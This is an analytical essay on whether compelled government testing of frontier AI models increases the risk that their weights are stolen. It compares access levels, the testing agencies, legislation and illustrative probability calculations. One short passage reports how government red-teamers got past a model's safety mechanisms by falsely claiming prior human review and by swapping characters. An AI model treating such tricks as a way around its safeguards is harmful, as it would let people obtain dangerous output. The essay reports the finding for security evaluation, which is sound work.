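# Whether Compelled Government Access to Frontier AI Models Increases the Risk of Weight Theft

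## What government access to a frontier model involves

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023 the US and UK governments have run bodies that test some of the models, often before public release. The testers mostly want to know how much a model could help someone break into computer networks or build a weapon. In both countries the companies take part by agreement, but several governments have, or are considering, powers to require participation.

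Opponents of such powers worry, among other things, that requiring a company to open its model to an agency exposes the model's weights to more people, and perhaps more machines. Anyone who steals the weights has the model permanently. How justified this worry is depends on the type of access, which can range from typing questions into a web page to keeping a full copy of the model on a government server.

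### Weights, and what a thief could do with them

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them. The program converts a user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many rounds of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights, runs huge quantities of text through the program, and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions.

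The file is large but manageable. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. At two bytes per weight, it takes up two terabytes. Developers seldom publish the size of their best models, but RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights, put frontier models in the terabytes and expected them to grow. Sending one terabyte over a gigabit-per-second line takes a little over two hours. A thief who sent it at a hundredth of that speed to avoid notice would need about nine days. RAND counts the size as an advantage for the defender, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to spot or block than that of a small file.

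Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. To run a stolen model, the thief needs only two more things, computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations). RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from them. RAND concluded that, with these, "abusing the model without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible".

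A paying customer, by contrast, sends text to the developer's machines, where the developer can log, filter or refuse it, limit how much each account can use the model, and close the account. A thief with the weights faces none of these controls. He can run as many copies as his chips allow, train the model further to remove its refusals of dangerous requests or make it better at a particular job, and pass the file on to others.

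The capabilities at stake have grown a good deal since RAND wrote. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official on an exercise in which Anthropic and US intelligence agencies used the company's Mythos model on highly sensitive government systems. The official said that Mythos found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could have exploited them in that time. This account is safer to rely on than Senator Mark Warner's earlier, stronger claim at a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". In another version of the story, the Associated Press (2026) described a letter from more than 100 cybersecurity specialists, who called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good". If they are right,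 a stolen copy would give a capable attacker less of an edge than the headlines suggest.

A developer cannot disable a stolen copy of its model the way a bank can cancel a stolen card, and further copies cost almost nothing to make. The developer can only wait for newer models to make the stolen one less valuable. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had "irreversibly leaked". The press reports it cites concern models from Meta in 2023 and from the French company Mistral in 2024.

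Weight theft is not a concern for models whose developers publish the weights. In August 2026, the White House told leading developers that the US government's testing programme would exclude such models, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, an article about remarks by a US intelligence official of that name.

### Four levels of access

The lowest level is black-box access, in which testers send inputs and read outputs through an interface, as any customer does. This is enough to find some weaknesses. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes how US government testers got past the safety mechanisms of Anthropic's models by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by swapping characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed both problems.

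When a model refuses to write attack code, testers cannot tell from ordinary use whether it is unable to write it or has only been trained to refuse. Developers therefore sometimes supply a safeguards-off version, with the refusals or filters removed, so that testers can measure the model's full ability. The testers still only send inputs and read outputs, but the outputs are more dangerous.

White-box access goes further and lets testers inspect or change the model's internals. For example, they may record the calculations that lead to an answer, or retrain the model slightly to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. Giving testers this access on the developer's machines need not let anyone copy the weights. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require unrestricted reading of the whole weight file, so a developer can place a copy-resistant interface between users and the weights.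 However, RAND was discussing developers' own operations, and some tests may need more access than such an interface allows.

At the highest level of access, an agency holds a full copy of the model and runs it on its own machines. The developer can no longer see what the agency does with the model or protect that copy.

| Level of access | What testers can do | Where the weights are | What an intruder at the agency gains |
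|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Send inputs, read outputs | With the developer | Use of the guarded model until the developer closes the account |
| Safeguards-off version, tested remotely | The same, without refusals or filters | With the developer | Use of the unguarded model until the developer closes the account |
| White-box access on the developer's machines | Inspect or change the internals | With the developer | Possibly a privileged route into systems near the weights |
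| Full copy held by an agency | Anything | With the developer and the agency | The weights |

Only the last step changes custody of the weights, meaning control of the machines that store and run them. At the lower levels, an intruder who has taken over a tester's computer still has to get into the developer's systems and copy the weights out. Access to a safeguards-off version may or may not change custody, depending on where that version runs.

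Public descriptions of real arrangements often don't make clear which level of access applies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a US government announcement of May 2026, states that developers "frequently" provide models with "reduced or removed safeguards" and that the agreements support testing in classified environments. It does not specify whether the models run on government machines during these tests or whether testers reach them over a connection to the developer. SecureWorld writes that companies "hand over" versions of their models, but the announcement does not confirm that companies transfer the weights.

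### Stolen access

A tester's stolen login is much less durable than stolen weights because the developer can revoke it. Two episodes in June 2026 showed how quickly a developer can cut off access, even for authorized customers. The Associated Press reported that the US administration had directed Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic complied by disabling both for all its customers. Later that month, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the same loss of access inside the National Security Agency. Anthropic could not have disabled a copy on the agency's own servers in this way.

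Revocation has limits. The developer must first notice that someone other than the tester is using the account, which is harder when the tester's job is to send alarming requests. The developer also cannot take back what the intruder has already obtained. If Mythos could find flaws in classified systems within hours, then even brief stolen access could do real damage, particularly to a version without safeguards. RAND also lists mimicry of a model's weights, along with copying and theft, among the risks it studied, so access can sometimes lead to a lasting loss. Still, the damage from stolen access is limited by how long the access lasts and what the intruder thinks to ask, while a thief with the weights can use them for years.

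### The official testers

In the United States, the main civilian tester of frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. By November 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with it in August 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI did so in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST said then that the center had done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It added that evaluators from other parts of government may take part, so people outside the center's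 staff can also have access.

The center is small for that job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and says it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move there outright.

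The UK AI Security Institute, set up by the British government in 2023, receives models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers. Its access has varied from month to month. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public release, but in September 2026 it did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed reports that the White House had asked both companies to hold back their next models until US authorities had tested them. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that pre-release access was back. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* presented this as a reversal by Washington. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him confirming that the institute was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When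 asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The third tester, the US National Security Agency (NSA), collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks. Under a June 2026 executive order, its director decides which models are capable enough for early government access. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the agency was taking a key role in the voluntary programme that followed the order. The official in the title, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba, did not confirm that any developer had given the agency an unreleased model, according to ExecutiveGov. ExecutiveGov wrote that the forms of such access could include a company-hosted service or a model inside a government-controlled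 environment.

The NSA also wants these models as tools. Vanguardia's *EU busca el dominio de la IA militar*, a Spanish-language report from August 2026, describes officials who relied on Mythos to find and fix security holes in the Pentagon's own systems, and tests of whether it could break into well-protected foreign networks. An agency that uses models this way has more reason to want its own copy than one that only evaluates them, because many classified networks have no outside connection and so can't reach a developer's servers.

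### Voluntary and compelled access

Access is compelled when a law requires the developer to give it or face a penalty or a bar on release. None of the American and British arrangements above is compelled in this sense. SecureWorld noted that in May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a mandatory review before release, but the order that the president signed in June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly states that it does not authorise one. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September is also voluntary, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

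In practice, the line between voluntary and compelled access is less clear. The US testing framework is confidential, and neither the government nor the companies have to disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the system "de facto" licensing. A developer deciding whether to decline an invitation would probably remember the June directive, which came ten days after the order and cut off every customer's access to two of Anthropic's models. The directive concerned foreign users, not testing, but it left little doubt that the government could harm a company by other means.

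Still, a developer that takes part voluntarily can refuse a particular tester or particular terms. Anthropic did not give the British institute Mythos 5.1, and nobody could fine it for that. Its reasons are not public, so its decision is not evidence that it doubted the institute's security. A developer could use this freedom to refuse to send a copy of the weights, insist that testers work over a connection it controls, or decline to work with an agency that had recently failed to protect others' confidential information.

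A law could compel a developer to give the government access but require only ordinary use through an interface, while a voluntary agreement could put a full copy of the model on a government server. Whether access is compelled and whether the government holds a copy are separate matters, and an argument about one does not settle the other. If testers would be given some access anyway, what does compulsion add to the risk that someone steals the weights?

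## The case that compelled access makes theft more likely

The security case against compelled access rests on the fact that a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights and can take it from whoever guards it worst. A law that makes a developer give an agency a copy adds another place to steal from, and one that requires only a connection to the developer's machines adds another route to the existing copy. Few people seem to have argued this at length in print. Most of the published arguments are remarks to journalists or single paragraphs in letters to regulators, usually by people more worried about something else.

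### Who has made the argument

Anthropic made the most direct statement of this case in September 2023, when British officials were negotiating with several AI companies over how far they could look inside the companies' models. Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit*, relaying a Financial Times report, says the talks touched on sharing weights. An Anthropic spokesperson said that this would have "significant security implications" and that the company was looking instead at "delivering the model via API", meaning over a connection to its own machines. Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies’ Technology* (2023), summarizing the same report, says developers were reluctant because sharing could disclose proprietary information and make them targets for cyberattacks. A company has commercial reasons to keep its technology to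 itself, so its security warnings deserve some suspicion. But Anthropic offered an alternative, which suggests that it objected to handing over a copy of the weights rather than to testing.

American trade associations raised security concerns a year later about a narrower proposal. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, proposed that companies training the largest models report to it every quarter. BIS thought the rule would cover at most 15 companies. The text, published in the Federal Register (2024), required companies to answer questions about who owned and possessed the weights, what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them, and how the models had performed in safety tests, but it did not require them to hand over the weights.

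The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade association with nearly 400 member companies, asked BIS to keep these answers in an isolated environment with measures against copying. SIIA (2024) cited "recent breaches affecting government-held information" and objected to sending the answers by email. Companies often encrypt an attachment and send the password in a separate email, which doesn't protect the file if an intruder can read the inbox. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade association, asked BIS to set out its security protocols in the rule, collect less data and find a safer channel than email (CCIA, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) addressed the issue in one sentence.

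None of the three opposed the reporting itself. They mainly wanted it less often, and they treated security as a condition. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that criticised the rule's thresholds, does not discuss the safety of the reported data in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants much stricter control of AI, supported the rule in its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) but still asked for careful handling and several tiers of confidentiality.

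These letters concern paperwork, but the information companies reported could have helped a thief. The order behind the rule also required companies to report the location of their large computing clusters. An intelligence service that obtained the BIS files would have learned where the machines were and how each developer protected its weights, so it would have needed much less reconnaissance.

The people who argued against government review of models in 2026 mostly did not discuss theft. Turner Loesel, a policy analyst at the James Madison Institute, a think tank, objects in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (2026) that a government able to block a release can extract political concessions. The consultant Michelle De Mooy accepts review in principle but criticises the secrecy of the current US process in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). The Washington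 Examiner's *AI panic is building the ultimate honeypot* uses the usual word for a tempting store of secrets, but it is about mandatory disclosures by company boards.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is the most systematic work on the risks of outside access, and its authors want more such access. The paper, from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It sorts the risks into seven categories, including theft of the model, theft of testers' credentials and access that persists. It concludes that each step towards deeper access allows more rigorous testing but carries greater security risk. Google supported the project. Its scope excluded government regulators, but a stolen credential works the same way whether its owner is a contractor or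 a civil servant.

### Why another holder matters

A developer's defences around its weights, such as a copy-resistant interface and alarms for large transfers, do not protect a second copy in a government data centre. The agency would have to rebuild these defences, and the copy would have to get there safely. The NSA may well be able to do this, but the much smaller US civilian testing centre seems less likely to manage it.

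An agency that tests every leading developer's models might also end up with all of them in one place. Someone who broke into the agency would then get every developer's models instead of just one developer's, which would justify a larger and more patient attack than any single company would. A store of five models would probably not be worth five times as much as one model, however, because the leading models do similar things and a thief who already has the best one gains less from the second. The store would be most valuable to someone who wanted to compare the models or did not know in advance which was best.

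Each new holder also brings in people the developer can't choose or dismiss, including an agency's staff, its contractors and the companies that maintain its computers. Evaluators from other agencies may join the US tests, so the group can extend beyond one office. Officials with security clearances may have gone through stricter checks than most software engineers, but the developer has to take that vetting on trust, and vetting sometimes fails, as it did with the NSA contractor Edward Snowden in 2013.

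The last step in the argument is that other governments will want copies of the weights too. A company that has given one government a copy can no longer claim that doing so is impossible, and would find it awkward to call the next government less trustworthy. Demands may also expand over time. Loesel describes how China required internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022, added security assessments for public AI services in 2023, and then started withholding approval until regulators were satisfied with a model's content. He is worried about censorship, but a duty to offer ordinary access could similarly expand into a duty to provide weights.

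How much weight this concern deserves depends on the country. China made its own demands without waiting for an American example, and OpenAI and Anthropic already keep their services out of China. A developer would find it much harder to leave Britain, the European Union or India, so the realistic danger is that several friendly governments each ask for a copy, and some are much less able to protect it than others.

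### The arithmetic

A small calculation shows how much the type of access matters. Its percentages are invented to illustrate the method, and nobody has published reliable figures to replace them.

Suppose that in any given year there is a 5% chance that someone steals the weights from the developer and a 2% chance that someone steals them from an agency with its own copy. If the two events are independent, the chance that neither happens is 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1%, so the chance of theft is 6.9%. The agency's copy raises the risk by 1.9 percentage points, or more than a third.

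Now suppose the agency has only a remote connection to the developer's machines, and this adds a 0.1% chance of theft. The total is 1 − (0.95 × 0.999) ≈ 5.1%, barely above the developer's own 5%. Each additional government adds another factor to the product.

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Yearly chance that someone steals the weights |
|---|---|
| Developer alone | 5.0% |
| One agency with a remote connection | 5.1% |
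| Five agencies with remote connections | 5.5% |
| One agency with a copy | 6.9% |
| Five agencies with copies | 14.1% |

The table leaves out the risk that a central store could lose every developer's weights at once. If five developers each face an independent 5% annual risk of theft, the chance that all five lose their weights in the same year is about one in three million. If one agency holds copies of all five, a single break-in can take them all, and the chance of that is at least 2%.

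The risks are unlikely to be independent. The developer and the agency may use the same faulty software, or the same foreign intelligence service may go after both, so thefts would tend to happen in the same years. When each holder has a copy, this lowers the total, because the chance that at least one loses the weights equals the developer's chance plus the agency's chance minus the chance that both do. If the agency loses its copy only in years when the developer does too, the total falls to 5%, because the second theft gives the thief nothing new. If the two thefts never happen in the same year, the total is 7%. As long as the 5% and the 2% are right, correlation cannot push the total outside that range.

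For remote access, correlation has the opposite effect and raises the added risk. An intruder who starts at the agency must first take over a tester's account or computer and then get from the testers' connection to the weights. The 0.1% could come from a 2% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second. But an attacker skilled enough to break into a national agency is probably better than average at breaking into a developer. If half of such intruders reached the weights, the remote connection would add 1 percentage point instead of 0.1, and the total would be about 6%. The low figure for remote access therefore depends on how well the developer separates the testers' interface from the weights.

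The percentages will also change, because attackers choose their targets. A new copy with weaker protection may draw them away from the developer, raising the agency's risk and lowering the developer's. The weakest holder therefore matters more than the formula suggests.

### What compulsion adds to voluntary access

The calculation is the same whether or not the developer agreed to the access. Compulsion therefore makes theft more likely when the developer would otherwise have refused or insisted on safer terms, but not when it would have let the same testers use the same connection anyway.

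Bloomberg Law noted that the companies in the 2023 British talks were under no obligation to share their technology, so Anthropic could resist giving up weights and propose a connection instead. If a law had required weights, Anthropic could have made the same argument, but the government could have insisted on them.

The 2024 BIS proposal is a mild example of compulsion. Companies would have had to email quarterly notices to the bureau and answer its follow-up questions in whatever "form and manner" it prescribed. Those that failed to comply would have risked civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*. A company that thought email unsafe could write to BIS, as the trade associations did, but it could not have refused to send the email once the rule was in force. BIS did call the information "extremely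 sensitive" and ask for advice on how to collect and store it. The Defense Production Act of 1950, the proposal's legal basis, also lets the president inspect a company's "premises or property" where this is necessary to administer the Act, so a later administration might try to demand more than reports.

Compulsion also weakens an agency's incentive to be careful. Under a voluntary arrangement, an agency that loses one company's secrets can expect the others to stop cooperating. An agency that can compel access will still get the next model, though it has other reasons to avoid a breach, such as embarrassment and angry legislators.

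Supporters of compulsion see the same freedom to refuse as the flaw in voluntary testing. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. He wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. Developers can refuse because an agency's security is poor or because they expect an unwelcome result, and outsiders usually cannot tell which.

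The freedom to refuse may also protect developers less than it appears to. If, as De Mooy thinks likely, American developers went along with government review in the summer of 2026 because resisting would have been worse for them, they may already have accepted arrangements that they would have rejected on security grounds alone. A statute could protect them better by limiting the agency to a remote connection, setting security standards for testers and letting the developer suspend access after a suspected breach. Without such terms, compelled access removes the developer's ability to refuse and adds no other protection.

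### Lessons from mandated access to communications

Computer security specialists have had a version of this dispute before. In *Keys Under Doormats*, fifteen of them (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) opposed calls for "exceptional access", which would have required technology companies to ensure that police could read encrypted messages. The paper argued that good practice was moving towards discarding keys after each use, so that a later theft reveals little, whereas exceptional access would require someone to keep them. The extra machinery would also make systems more complicated and so more prone to flaws. It warned that the stored keys would become a concentrated target, and cited the recent breach of the US Office of Personnel Management. It also raised the question of which governments would qualify, since a company selling worldwide would face the same demand from many police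 forces.

Much of this also applies to an agency that holds copies of several developers' weights, with two important differences. First, end-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, so a mandate for access would create a stored secret where none existed. Model weights are already stored on the developer's machines and could be stolen from there, so a mandate would increase an existing risk by an amount that depends on the type of access. Second, police wanted access to any message, at short notice and at any hour, and Abelson and colleagues thought this would rule out precautions such as keeping keys offline or dividing them among several holders. Testers of an AI model work for a few weeks, scheduled in advance, so they can tolerate slow procedures, and a copy made for a test could be temporary.

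A more recent case supports the objection that access inside the company is also dangerous. Since 1994 a US law has required telephone carriers to build their networks so that they can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024 American officials revealed that a hacking group known as Salt Typhoon, which they link to the Chinese state, had broken into several carriers. That November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the intruders had copied some information that was subject to law enforcement requests under court orders. The carriers ran the wiretap systems themselves, on their own premises, which for an AI developer would count as the safer, developer-hosted kind of access.

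Hinckley Allen drew on the case soon after it became public, asking "How will the government protect such data against foreign state actors" in light of Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, another Chinese group that had infiltrated American infrastructure. Salt Typhoon broke into private companies, so the case is better evidence about mandated interfaces than about government storage.

Even there, public accounts suggest that the intruders entered the carriers' networks through unpatched equipment and poorly protected administrator accounts, and reached the wiretap systems afterwards. If that is right, the mandate gave them something worth taking, including clues about whom the US government was watching, but not a way in. A case in Greece came closer to the objection. In 2004 and 2005, intruders in the network of Vodafone Greece secretly activated the wiretapping function in the company's exchanges,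 which they would otherwise have had to build themselves, and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

The Greek case suggests that, for AI models, the risk of theft depends on what the testers' interface can do. An intruder would gain little from one more account like those that millions of customers already have, but a tool for white-box testing could help him get past the barriers that keep the weights from being taken.

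Abelson and colleagues did not rule out every possible scheme, but they listed questions that a government should answer first. Statewatch's *Keys Under Doormats* quotes their condition that "Absent a concrete technical proposal, and without adequate answers to the questions", legislators should not go ahead. The same test suits proposals for access to AI models, but some supporters of these proposals have not applied it. A Senate bill of September 2025 would require developers to disclose information, including their weights, to the US Department of Energy before deployment. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises the bill and suggests adding international coordination and earlier disclosure, but it does not address how the department would protect the weights from theft.

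## The case that access need not raise the risk and could lower it

Supporters of compelled access have two replies to the worry about theft. One is that a law can require testing while the weights stay on the developer's machines, so the worry is a reason to draft the law carefully. The other is that governments are better than companies at stopping foreign spies, so working closely with a government could make a developer's weights safer. The two replies tend to come from different people. The second comes mostly from national security specialists and members of Congress, many of whom propose only voluntary help, which by itself does not support compulsion.

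### Testing without custody

A law could require what Anthropic offered British officials in 2023, a connection to the model instead of its weights, though nobody seems to have argued this at length. In the earlier calculation, which used invented percentages, providing a connection instead of the weights cut the added yearly risk of theft from 1.9 percentage points to 0.1.

Legislators could also avoid giving agencies any access to the model. Under one draft bill, licensed private auditors would check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. These auditors would probably need documents and interviews more than access to the model. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the same draft would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine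 the measures that protect model weights.

The Senate bill of September 2025 would go further by sending model weights to the Department of Energy. MIRI describes an evaluation programme that would look for weapons potential, loss of human control and scheming, which means an AI system deceiving the people who oversee it. The department wouldn't need the weights to measure weapons knowledge, because testers can ask the model questions and grade its answers. Testers studying scheming may want to examine the model's internals, but they could do this on the developer's machines if the developer built the tools.

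The reply that testing does not require custody is weaker when a law requires "access" and leaves the details for later. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026 with Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes this as "full access", which could mean a login or a copy of the model. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the NSA and the Defense Department, so officials could decide on custody after Congress had voted. Anyone who defends the bill with this reply should want the statute to state that testing does not require custody.

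A remote connection also carries some risk. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) quotes Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study of weight security, who said there is "not a reliable way" to put an AI system on the internet and be sure nobody can extract its weights. One more connection adds little risk after a model is released, but before release a tester's connection may be one of the few from outside the company, so how the developer builds it matters more.

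### Government as a security provider

Many people who want government help think no company can hold off a determined state by itself. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article from 2025, argues that AI companies lack the government's "unique tools, authorities, and resources" for countering such attackers. A company can dismiss an employee it suspects of spying, but it can't tap his phone or arrest him. It also sees only the attacks on its own network, while an intelligence agency may be reading the attackers' plans.

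*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the security help the US government could offer. The RAND study drew on 17 interviews and on seven existing security regimes, in industries from nuclear power to payment cards. One kind of help is red teaming, in which friendly experts attack a network to find its weaknesses. Companies already do this themselves or hire others to do it, but government teams can use classified knowledge of foreign hackers' methods to imitate them, and they can take longer. Commercial exercises typically last two to three months, but a team from the US cybersecurity agency CISA spent eight months attacking a federal civilian agency and compromised its network.

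The government can also help by checking job applicants for links to foreign intelligence services, which a company can't easily do. Mitch and colleagues point to a federal programme that screened people seeking access to chemical plants against a terrorism watchlist and identified at least ten with suspected links to terrorism. Full security clearances require US citizenship, which would be a problem for AI companies because many leading researchers come from abroad. Mitch and colleagues therefore suggest a lighter check that could also cover foreign nationals, though the government would need new legal authority to run it.

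Mitch and colleagues compared four ways of improving developers' security. They rated security "high" under standards the government enforces by law and "low" under self-regulation with voluntary government help. Requirements for companies that sell to the government, and certification by an industry body, fell in between. The ratings are the researchers' judgements about hypothetical schemes, so they don't measure how much any scheme would reduce the risk of theft.

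Under the scheme with the high rating, a regulator in the Commerce Department would set security standards for developers of the largest models and inspect their premises. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and NSA or CISA teams could test their networks by attacking them. The worst violations would carry fines starting at $10 million, and the regulator could halt training runs until the developer fixed the problems.

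The scheme is compulsory, but it sorts developers by how much computation they used to train a model, so officials wouldn't have to test what the model can do. Its high rating doesn't by itself justify compelled testing, because an opponent of testing could also support the scheme. The scheme would create some security risk, because developers would send the regulator their security plans and the results of scans for weaknesses in their networks. A thief who broke into the regulator could use these to break into any of the developers.

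Congress has focused more on advice than on enforcement. The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), a House bill, would direct the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending advanced AI against theft by states and other well-resourced attackers. The agency would identify weak points at developers and in their data centres, work out which components would help a thief most, and describe how to detect and respond to attacks. It would consult developers, review their security documents and visit their facilities. The final report would have a public version and could have a classified annex. Congress had not passed the bill by January 2026, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

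The sponsors talked mostly about China. The press release, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2025), cites evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Distillation doesn't require the weights, so protecting them better would not have stopped it.

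Gottheimer, who helped introduce the playbook bill, now also wants mandatory testing. In November 2026 he said that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reported. His argument is mainly about the quality of the tests. Cleared testers can compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons or hacking, which private testers usually can't see.

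If NSA staff with clearances replaced private testers, the people near the model would probably be better vetted. But NSA staff seem more likely to be added to the private testers, which would increase the number of people with access, because Anthropic and OpenAI both committed in September 2026 to giving teams of outside evaluators deep access. For Anthropic, this means giving evaluators desks in its offices, access badges and company laptops, New Jersey 101.5 reports. An official with a remote connection would add little risk by comparison.

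Some proposals would involve the government much more. The playbook bill asks the NSA to identify any security levels that would require "substantial involvement" by the government in developing or overseeing the most advanced systems. It also asks for a description of a hypothetical project to build such systems in a highly secure government environment. AI Frontiers considers what such a project would need to keep out an intelligence service with a thousand or more people working on the theft, the threat addressed by RAND's highest security level. The weights would be kept in heavily fortified data centres with no connection to the outside world, and staff would undergo long background checks and then continual monitoring.

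The government learned some of these methods from its own failures. Anne Neuberger, who was the NSA's chief risk officer after Edward Snowden's leaks, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to recognise that "trusted insiders could pose real threats". The NSA now requires two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks, a rule it adopted after losing a great many secrets. This experience would be useful to AI developers, few of which have had to assume that their own staff might be spies.

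If the only copy of the weights sat in such a facility, the number of holders would not increase, and the effect on theft risk would depend on whether the government guarded that copy better than the developer would have. Critics doubt that such a project could hire the staff it needs. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a start-up if they were required to live somewhere remote. Nevo replied that the strictest rules would cover only the small groups working directly with the weights.

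### How much the help would have to achieve

The earlier calculation assumed that the developer's risk stays the same when an agency gets involved. Suppose instead that government help lowers the developer's yearly risk of losing the weights from 5% to 3%, and that the agency holds a copy with a 2% risk of its own. The chance that neither loses the weights is 0.97 × 0.98 = 95.1%, so the total risk is 4.9%, slightly below the 5% the developer faced alone.

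This is close to the break-even point. To offset the risk added by the agency's copy, the help has to lower the developer's risk to about 3.1%, a cut of nearly two-fifths. If the agency has only a remote connection with a 0.1% risk, a cut of about a fiftieth is enough.

The agency's copy also adds less risk when the developer's security is weak. If the developer's annual risk of theft is 30%, the chance that neither loses the weights is 0.70 × 0.98 = 68.6%, so the total risk is 31.4%. The copy adds only 1.4 points because in 30% of years a thief takes the weights from the developer anyway. Help that reduced this developer's risk by a twentieth would offset this increase.

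| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Yearly chance that someone steals the weights |
|---|---|
| Developer alone | 5.0% |
| Developer with government help, no access | 3.0% |
| Developer with help, agency with a remote connection | 3.1% |
| Developer with help, agency with a copy | 4.9% |
| Weak developer alone | 30.0% |
| Weak developer without help, agency with a copy | 31.4% |

The example of the weak developer probably understates the risk that access adds. The developer's risk could be 30% because very capable attackers want the weights. They would want the agency's copy too, so the 2% figure is right only if the agency is far better defended against them. If the agency's risk were also 30%, the total would be 51%. The other likely reason is that the developer's defences are poor. Such a developer would probably guard the testers' connection badly too, so 0.1% would be too low for remote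 access.

### The objectors' answers

An opponent of compelled access can accept these numbers and still object, because the lowest risk in the table belongs to the developer that gets government help and gives no access. The government can help secure a model without testing it. Congress enacted a narrower version of the playbook idea in December 2025, as part of the annual defence bill. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (AGORA, 2025) requires the NSA to develop guidance on defending AI technology from theft by hostile states. The agency may work with companies "on a voluntary basis" and provide them with computing resources. Most of what the Cipher Brief article recommends, such as sharing intelligence and publishing security guidelines, is also voluntary.

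Supporters can respond that voluntary help reaches only companies that want it. Mitch and colleagues warn that developers in a race may neglect security if they think their rivals are doing the same. They also expect some developers to be reluctant to let government red teams into their networks, partly because the teams might find flaws that bring more scrutiny. These are good reasons to compel developers to meet security standards, but they don't show that the government must also test the models.

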